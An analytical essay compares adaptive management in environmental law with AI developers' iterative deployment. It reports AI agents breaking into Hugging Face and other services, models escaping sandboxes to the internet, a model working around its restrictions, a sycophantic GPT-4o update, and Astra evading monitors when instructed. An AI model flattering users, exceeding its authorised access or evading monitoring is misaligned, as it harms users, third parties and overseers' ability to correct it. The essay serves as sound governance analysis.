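In 2009 a judge allowed the Forest Service to reduce its monitoring of sensitive species in the Sierra Nevada. He thought it "presumes too much" to argue that more data would have led the agency to change a particular project. Ruhl and Fischman see this partly as a sign of how rarely adaptive management plans contain enforceable commitments to revise projects. When a plan doesn't firmly commit the agency to act on its data, as in this case, it is hard to persuade a judge that losing the data matters.

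### New Zealand's test for salmon farms

New Zealand's Supreme Court set out a more general test in *Sustain Our Sounds v New Zealand King Salmon* (2014), a case about new salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a network of sea inlets. Waste from the farms adds nitrogen to the water, which can feed harmful algal blooms. A board of inquiry had approved some of the farms on conditions that included monitoring and increasing the amount of fish feed gradually. A local group argued that the board knew too little about the water to rely on adaptive management.

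The court held that officials cannot consider adaptive management unless they have enough evidence to be reasonably assured that it will reduce the uncertainty and manage the remaining risk. If they do, they must decide whether to allow the activity under an adaptive plan or prohibit it until they know more. The decision depends on how serious the risk is, how important the activity is, how uncertain the effects are, and how far adaptive management would reduce the risk and the uncertainty.

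To judge whether an adaptive plan would do enough, the court looked for four things:

- good information about the environment before the activity begins
- effective monitoring with suitable indicators
- thresholds that trigger action before the damage becomes too great
- effects that people can remedy before they become irreversible

The last of these is missing from most of the American NEPA rulings. The Muskrat Falls reservoir and the end pit lakes at the Kearl mine would both have had difficulty meeting it.

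The salmon farms were a better candidate for adaptive management because a company can cut feed or remove its pens, and the conditions required it to start small. The court dismissed the group's appeal, so a project can be approved even under this demanding test. The test also leaves much to the judgement of officials, who have to decide how important a salmon farm is.

In the Canadian winter road case, Justice Evans presented adaptive management as a counterweight to the precautionary principle. The New Zealand judges instead treated it as one way of being precautionary, available only if the plan is good enough.

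### American review since 2025

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court made NEPA challenges of any kind harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had overturned the approval, ruling that the agency had not adequately studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, although three of the eight justices who took part gave narrower reasons.

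Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, told judges to defer substantially to agencies about which effects to study and in how much detail. Even a flawed impact statement does not necessarily defeat an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better one. He also wrote that NEPA was meant to inform agencies' decisions, not paralyse them, which is close to what Evans wrote about precaution 22 years earlier.

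The case was not about adaptive management, but it probably weakens arguments like those that succeeded in the campfire and gold mine cases. Judges must now defer to agencies on questions such as how thoroughly to study a future remedy. A plan as empty as the one for New York Harbor might still fail, because an agency must give reasons even when judges defer to it.

The written rules have also changed. Since the 1970s, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued regulations on how every federal agency must apply NEPA. After an order from President Trump, it withdrew all of them effective April 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures. The Interior Department, which had done much to promote adaptive management, moved most of its binding NEPA rules into a handbook in 2025.

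One of the Council's last additions would have helped with broken promises. From July 2024, an agency that relied on mitigation in its analysis and decision generally had to publish a plan for monitoring the mitigation and ensuring compliance. The requirement lasted about seven months, until a federal judge in North Dakota struck down the 2024 rules in February 2025.

*Seven County* interpreted only NEPA. It did not change the Endangered Species Act, under which Wanger had rejected the smelt plan.

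## Do AI developers make the same argument for iterative deployment?

Judge Wanger could reject the smelt plan because the waterworks needed a legal finding about the fish. Most AI developers need no comparable permit to release a model, so they don't have to convince an official that they will correct their mistakes. OpenAI has still spent years explaining why it releases models whose effects it can't fully predict. Its argument shares most of its premises with the mining company's, but OpenAI treats learning as one of the main reasons to release a model, whereas the mining company offers to learn in order to limit the damage.

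Other developers may reason differently. Anthropic and Google also release one model after another, but that doesn't show they accept OpenAI's argument, because they could release them for commercial reasons alone. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for setting out its thinking in detail and called on the other major labs to publish similar documents.

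### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It could produce several coherent paragraphs. The company thought the model was useful but worried that people might write phishing emails with it, so it released only a small version at first. In a submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) quotes its explanation from the time, that a staged release would give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". After seeing no significant misuse, OpenAI published the full model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify a copy of the model.

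In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. It said that selling access would help pay for research. It also argued that a hosted model was safer because the company could restrict access if people found harmful uses, which it couldn't do once it had published the weights.

OpenAI made a stronger claim for release in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which argues that deployment had taught the company far more than research alone could have. Staff had prepared for dangers such as political disinformation, but they also found people using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of the model's outputs because past propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the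 rules, and staff came to think short posts might be the greater risk.

That episode does resemble adaptive management. OpenAI had a theory about the danger, a measure based on the theory, and a test whose results counted against both. But the company was reporting on itself and gave few figures. It also admitted that its internal studies of the models' effects on society had often left it with more questions than answers.

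The 2024 submission repeats the previous year's line that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and attaches a condition. OpenAI now had a safety framework, a published policy tying levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under it, OpenAI would not release a model it rated a high or critical risk unless safeguards reduced the risk to medium.

### Continuous progress

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the premise that connects the rest. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in a single jump. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, people can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and society has time to adapt.

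OpenAI qualifies this by saying that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model's risks ever outweigh its benefits, the company says it may test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model has developed.

In July 2026 OpenAI restated the case after pausing an internal model that had worked around its restrictions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use and be able to pause that use, withdraw a model or restore an earlier version. This version of the argument is more cautious because it concerns limited use inside the company and doesn't depend on progress being continuous.

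OpenAI does not number its premises, but its statements over these years add up to roughly this argument:

1. Laboratory tests can't show everything that people will do with a system, or everything the system will do.
2. Real use will show much of what the tests missed.
3. Progress is continuous, so this system is only a modest step beyond the last one.
4. Problems will therefore appear while they are still small, and the lessons will apply to the next system.
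5. The developer will act on those lessons.
6. Society will use the time to adapt.
7. So releasing this system helps make later, more powerful systems safe.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they justify only some real use, which a developer can often get without releasing a model to everyone. In 2022 OpenAI described starting with small groups to learn before larger launches. In 2026 it learned a good deal from a model it had not released at all.

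An invented example shows why the size of a release matters. The risky project discussed earlier was worth about −32 when each step of correction worked 80% of the time. Suppose that releasing an AI model to the public has the same value, but also gives the developer lessons that prevent 25 of harm later. The total is still negative, at −7. A trial with a tenth of the users might lose only about 3 and produce lessons worth 20, for a total of +17. The lessons justify the trial but not the full release, which would add only 5 more in lessons and lose another 29. This assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which would be false if a single user could do enormous damage with the model or if the model could escape its developer's control.

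### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 post, OpenAI uses GPT-2 to illustrate its old way of thinking. The company says it treated the model with "outsized caution" because it expected AGI to come as a jump. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped write the 2022 post, objected to this account. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of the post but said GPT-2's release was already fully consistent with iterative deployment. The company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of its caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

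OpenAI's earlier account supports Brundage on how the release worked. In its 2024 submission, OpenAI starts its history with GPT-2's staged release and goes on to praise iterative deployment across its releases. It is harder to check what staff believed about AGI in 2019, though Brundage took part in the discussions. OpenAI also seems to have softened the passage. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2, but the post now reads "initially didn't release".

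Brundage was more worried about future models. He thought the post was setting up a burden of proof under which the company would act only on overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and "otherwise, just keep shipping". The post's stated policy is better than that, since it says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But a company that later judges a precaution excessive because nothing went wrong will find the next one harder to justify.

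Mowshowitz answered the same post, without mentioning Brundage, and reached a similar view of GPT-2. Critics at the time had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately. The model turned out to do no serious harm, but the worries about it look silly only in hindsight. He argues that the point of releasing it in stages was to test whether it was harmful while OpenAI could still turn it off.

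He supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He also thinks that OpenAI's case for it is primarily a business case, "the same as everyone else's", and that safety happens to favor the same approach for now. If he is right, the present agreement between the two motives is little evidence of what companies will do when they conflict. A company that releases models for the revenue can always justify another release by saying it has more to learn.

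### Who has brought adaptive management to AI

Several writers have recommended borrowing adaptive methods from environmental policy. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, want governments to revise AI rules quickly as the technology changes, using expert committees and scheduled updates. They list four drawbacks of this approach: weak oversight, shallow analysis, uncertainty for businesses, and regulatory capture, in which industry gains too much influence over the rules. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. It also recommends separate planning for extreme risks, such as working through scenarios in advance.

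Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, recommend the principles of adaptive management by name. But they warn that by the time officials understand an AI system's effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively. Officials may therefore have to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from safety tests. If harm could spread quickly, delay may do many times more damage than early action, so precaution can be justified despite its drawbacks. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen see precaution and adaptation as compatible, as the New Zealand judges did in the salmon case.

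Kolt and colleagues differ from Fischman and Ruhl over triggers. They observe that prominent AI laws and frameworks don't specify what information would lead to a change, and think this may be an advantage because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency. Fischman and Ruhl treat missing thresholds as one of the marks of AM-lite. Both views can be right, because a government can use the flexibility in its rules to restrict a developer, while flexibility in a developer's own promises mainly gives the developer more freedom.

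These proposals are about governments adapting their rules. A developer promising to adapt its own product is in the same position as the mining company, so the worry about cover is more relevant there. Two critics in Nolan's article come close to raising it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called OpenAI's 2025 post "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without proper testing. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said the post read like an advance justification for actions that might not meet the company's past safety standards.

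Neither of them mentions mines or dams in the article, and neither Reuel and Undheim nor Kolt and colleagues discuss adaptive management as a way to win approval for a risky project. So none of them makes the comparison that follows, and its value depends on whether the two arguments match.

### Comparing the two arguments

Both arguments start from uncertainty, which Mowshowitz points out is a reason for caution in AI too. He writes that if a developer is unsure enough about whether a release is safe, it would be strange to "embrace" the uncertainty by releasing the model anyway.

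In both fields, the party that gains from proceeding usually does the monitoring. An AI developer can see how customers use its hosted model, and outsiders mostly can't. This works well for some problems. OpenAI reported in 2022 that customers overwhelmingly preferred models trained to follow their intentions, and that these models were also less likely to produce harmful or incorrect answers. So the company had a commercial reason to find and fix faults that customers disliked. But it conceded that a customer's interests and society's can differ. For example, fully automated copywriting may help the people who sell the copy but make the internet worse for everyone else. Similarly, a mining company has more reason to notice a broken pump than selenium in a river that other people use.

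A promise to learn later can also take the place of evidence about the current release. Officials approved the Kearl mine without knowing how many yellow rails lived on the site, and recommended more study. In 2025 OpenAI said it wanted to learn from real-world use how to ensure the safety of its new reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI also tests models before release, so it had some evidence. The danger is greatest when those tests are inconclusive, because a developer can then present its ignorance as a reason to release the model and learn from its use.

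An AI developer usually approves its own release and later decides for itself whether to correct it, so the promise to adjust persuades people such as customers, employees and legislators rather than a permitting agency. The promise may even help prevent a permit requirement from being introduced. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was part of a wider effort to minimise government oversight. The post alone can't prove that accusation about motive, but a promise to adjust can help minimise oversight even when the company means it.

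Competition also complicates the AI case. The Grassy Mountain panel kept selenium from Benga's mine out of the local rivers by refusing the project, whatever other companies did elsewhere. If one AI developer holds back a model, a rival may release something similar, so the delay may prevent less harm. But rivals also react to releases. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a starting gun that greatly increased spending on AI, and notes that if everyone gets used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, each company's decision influences the others. A developer that cites its competitors as a reason to proceed may be partly responsible for their pace.

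The two cases also differ in who benefits from the learning. The dam operator monitors a river to treat that same river better. AI developers can repair a model already in use, but many lessons apply only to the next one. OpenAI admitted that it had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. It put more effort into filtering for later models, but that did little for people who had already received toxic answers from GPT-3. Still, OpenAI carried the lesson from one model to the next, whereas Camacho found no such systematic learning between US habitat permits.

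### What a developer can take back

One clear advantage of AI over most mines and dams is that a company hosting a model on its own computers can change, restrict or switch off the model quickly, while the mercury in a flooded valley may take decades to decline. In the 2024 submission, OpenAI describes working with Microsoft to detect state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and to disrupt their operations. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with the company.

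Publishing weights is therefore more like flooding the valley. It has benefits, including letting outside researchers study a model's internal workings, but the developer can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI accepts that developers should first test such a model for the ways malicious users might modify it. If the model would still be too dangerous, the remaining option is to prepare the rest of the world for it, for example by strengthening cyber defences. OpenAI could use what it had learned from smaller versions of GPT-2 to decide whether to publish the full weights, but once it had published them, it could apply new lessons only to later models.

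Even if a company keeps the weights and can withdraw a model, it cannot undo what people have already done with it. In 2026 an OpenAI model, against its instructions, posted a language-model training technique to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the technique and used it in their own work. This did no harm, but instructions for a weapon would be just as hard to recall. A capable enough model might also copy itself out of the developer's reach, which is why Mowshowitz counts such models among the releases that a company may be unable to undo.

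OpenAI responds by stacking several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. How much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three safeguards stops 80% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only 0.8% of those actions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. If they all miss the same actions, 20% get through. Mowshowitz fears that highly capable models would bring the figure closer to 20%, because the skills a model needs to evade one safeguard would mostly help it evade the others.

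### When the failure is too large to learn from

In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try" with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, because if it has the wrong aims, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake or correct it. He accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems.

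Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from weaker systems will be enough. Developers can train a model only under conditions they survive, so its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous conditions that it never met in training. Some problems, such as a system behaving well to deceive its testers, may not appear until the system is very capable. Others may come back after an early fix seemed to work. If he is right about the danger, a system that capable would fail the New Zealand court's test, because nobody could remedy the effects.

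Learning can also fail without a catastrophe. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) starts from the ordinary engineering method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth thinks humanity would probably survive if this method worked for AI, so he looks for cases where it fails.

One way iteration can fail is that people may not see the problem in time. Wentworth's environmental example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly and poisoned people slowly. A short laboratory test could not have revealed the harm. That would have taken a large-scale test lasting decades, and the public's use of leaded gasoline more or less became that test. Data about how people use a chatbot arrive quickly, but that doesn't help much with a harm that builds up over twenty years.

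Trying to fix problems can also hide them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the messages disappear but the errors remain. He thinks a common way of training AI, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they like, has the same flaw. It removes faults that the raters notice and can favour faults that they overlook. Environmental managers mostly don't have this problem, because although a company may sample a lake badly, the sampling doesn't make the pollution harder to detect.

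Some reply that if AI progress is continuous, developers should see smaller, survivable versions of most problems first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano accepts that people have to get AI right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky also expects some learning from weaker systems, so they disagree mainly about how much of it will still apply to dangerous ones.

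*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, estimates the odds of success in a hopeful case, where researchers keep a human-level AI under very tight control and try to improve it step by step until it reliably accepts correction. The essay gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that the researchers fail because they misunderstand what they are aiming for. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The figures are guesses, and the essay calls the attempt reckless but argues that success is unlikely, not impossible. An objection in the comments is that the training would reward only behaviour that looks cooperative, so researchers could easily misread what they were measuring.

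The abilities that matter can also change suddenly even when progress is continuous on average. Kolt and colleagues explain that a model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but specific abilities are much harder to forecast. OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, when earlier models had solved 2%. A jump in mathematical ability doesn't in itself make a model more dangerous, but it shows that successive models can differ a great deal. Holling's group had a similar worry about thresholds in ecosystems.

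Trager told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would be like that. The continuity argument is therefore strongest for small steps, and a developer that relies on it needs evidence before release that the new model is a small step from the last one.

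## Has learning from release changed what AI developers do?

Iterative deployment makes later AI systems safer only if the developer acts on what it learns. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to decide whether to do that since 2025. The questions that exposed weak plans at mines and dams are useful here too:

- Had the developer set a threshold in advance?
- Who noticed the harm?
- What did the developer change, and how fast?
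- Did the change last?

Most answers come from the developers, especially OpenAI, which has described its failures in some detail. Outsiders can rarely check what it says.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

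OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked like an improvement when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

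OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch tests measured it. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

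This trial measured the wrong thing, though small trials are usually a low-risk way to learn. Suppose 1,000 people try a flattering chatbot and 600 prefer it to the old one. Twenty of the 600 quit their jobs because it praised their hopeless business plans. The company sees 60% approval and no complaints, because those twenty are delighted with the advice for at least the first week.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly once the update was public, and the whole episode lasted about five days. The company watched the reactions for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see from internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

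OpenAI also promised to change its launch checks, which is harder than restoring an old model. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user ratings were good.

It is hard to tell how well these changes have lasted. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the states allege that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Some of these allegations may concern versions of ChatGPT released before the new checks.

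### The long-running model

In 2026 some OpenAI staff began using an unreleased model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods. It disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When a restriction blocked earlier models, they would stop and go back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

There was no threshold for this behaviour either, because OpenAI's existing tests did not capture it. The company noticed the behaviour because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. OpenAI paused access, then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. If the monitor detects a problem, it can stop the session and prompt the user to review it.

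Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had gone wrong, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then let staff use the model again, with limits, and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention since.

This is fairly close to the adaptive management cycle, closer than anything Olszynski found in Alberta. But OpenAI did not say what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and the reruns could not reproduce the original conditions exactly. The person who decides whether a stopped session continues also wants the task finished. OpenAI called the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting them to interrupt people less. That may be sensible, but OpenAI published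 no limit on how many unwanted actions the safeguards may miss, so outsiders can't tell when the adjustments have gone too far.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

### The Hugging Face break-in

On the same day, OpenAI worked out that its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that can take actions on a computer as well as write text. These agents were being tested for hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Fortune (2026) reported that they also got into four other services, which it did not name.

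Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Outsiders noticed other incidents too. On 29 July, a testing company called Irregular told OpenAI that models had reached the public internet during one of its evaluations because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

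OpenAI already had safeguards that might have helped. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later testing suggested the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. So part of the company's mistake was where it applied its safeguards. Lessons seem not to have passed from one part of the company to another, much as with the US habitat permits.

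A lot happened over the next four months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in |
| 7 August | It decides that a coming model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | It announces that it paused some training for two weeks, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
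| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| Late September | News breaks that it has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumes training |
| 23 October | It discloses that training has resumed |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI, and OpenAI signs agreements with four outside evaluators |

The August pause stopped only reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release, while smaller training runs and work on products continued. But with the pause, OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly, and many projects had to wait until they met the new standard. It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

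OpenAI also adopted a rule for when to pause work. If monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Unlike an AM-lite plan, this rule has both a threshold and a defined response. It also requires a researcher who wants to continue to show that nothing is wrong, so uncertainty counts in favour of stopping, the reverse of what happened at Glen Canyon.

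### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, a threshold the company had set in advance in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

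Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The threshold measures what a model can do, so a developer can respond before the model hurts anyone. The trigger at Pinedale required a response only after deer numbers had declined.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and added safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested this might be the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical, and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

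OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Adaptive management recommends revising a rule after a bad surprise, and the old framework had been a poor guide to the dangers of training and testing. But when a company revises its rules just as a model reaches one of the thresholds, it is harder for others to judge whether the company followed those rules.

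OpenAI did have evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that had gone wrong and turned them into decoy tests, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour.

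Cutting the problem in half is a real improvement, but does not eliminate it. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's warning that finding no failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

More worryingly, the card also shows that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade the monitors, so it is weak evidence of how often Astra would do so unprompted. But monitoring was one of OpenAI's main corrections after the break-in, and it became less dependable with the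 company's next major model.

### The September pause

On 20 September a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model in training limited access to the internet. This was an early test of the company's rule for stopping, which it had announced only a month earlier. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the alert had the highest priority, which seems likely, staff were supposed to stop the run within 30 minutes unless they could rule out a problem.

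OpenAI had therefore become good at detecting this kind of failure before it became good at stopping it. As with the mine beside the lake, better detection helps little if the remedy fails.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying some of the agents escaped and reached the live internet through flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

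OpenAI resumed on stricter terms. Its most advanced models now train without access to the live internet. It has also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control addresses what went wrong in September because it doesn't depend on each research project having a working shutdown of its own.

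OpenAI set these terms and decided for itself that it had met them. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. It claimed only that it had found no route to the internet in the repaired systems that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors.

A day earlier, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

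### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of 18 November, presents this decision and the training pause as part of how the company manages risk, and requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage.

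This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before customers had the model, and it could have released the model with a warning and more monitoring. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update to let bad behaviour block a launch.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is harder to interpret because the news came about a week after the September incident, when the company was under close scrutiny and another failure could have been very damaging. A company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same choice. Shelving a model when few people were watching would be stronger evidence of learning.

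### Anthropic's halt

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Axios reported that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In February it had softened an earlier promise to pause, so both steps were probably voluntary.

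Stopping outside evaluations prevents further accidents in those tests, but it also leaves fewer independent people looking for problems. Outside testers had found some of OpenAI's incidents before OpenAI did.

### Did release teach these lessons?

Only the GPT-4o update caused harm through a public release. OpenAI found the long-running model's problems during internal use, the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and the September incident during training.

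OpenAI counts internal use as deployment, so the long-running model supports its case for limited, closely monitored use, but not for a wide release. The GPT-4o update is weaker support than it first appears, because some testers had sensed the problem before the public did, and OpenAI could have learned the same lesson by taking them seriously.

The break-in is awkward for OpenAI's critics too, who usually demand that a company test a model thoroughly before releasing it. Here the testing itself did the harm, and a company that never released anything could have broken into Hugging Face in the same way. It is as if a mining company had polluted the lake during exploratory drilling, before it applied for a permit. Rules that apply only when a developer releases a model would have taken effect too late to prevent the break-in.

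OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to be writing full ones yet.

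### How much credit OpenAI deserves

OpenAI has a better record of correction than most Alberta energy companies Olszynski studied. It withdrew an update within days, stopped important training twice, accepted a lasting increase in its computing costs and held back a model it had planned to sell. It also published many of the embarrassing details.

A sceptic can still point out that OpenAI chose what to pause and when to start again. One training pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge will take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the break-in was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and that it was one of 80 known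 incidents. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that it has investigated openly and that every major lab has identified the same problem.

The short pauses are weak evidence against OpenAI. If engineers can fix a flaw in 11 days, a six-month pause would mostly waste time. Whether the failures recur matters more. One did in September, a month after OpenAI announced its security overhaul, but OpenAI noticed it within minutes and appears to have contained it before it did comparable damage. By the company's own account, the corrections are working, but not yet reliably.

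The sceptics' case is stronger on control. OpenAI did not need outside approval to end either pause, and it has not yet had to continue a pause that it wanted to end. Its conduct so far is little evidence of what it would do if a correction took a year and a competitor was about to overtake it.

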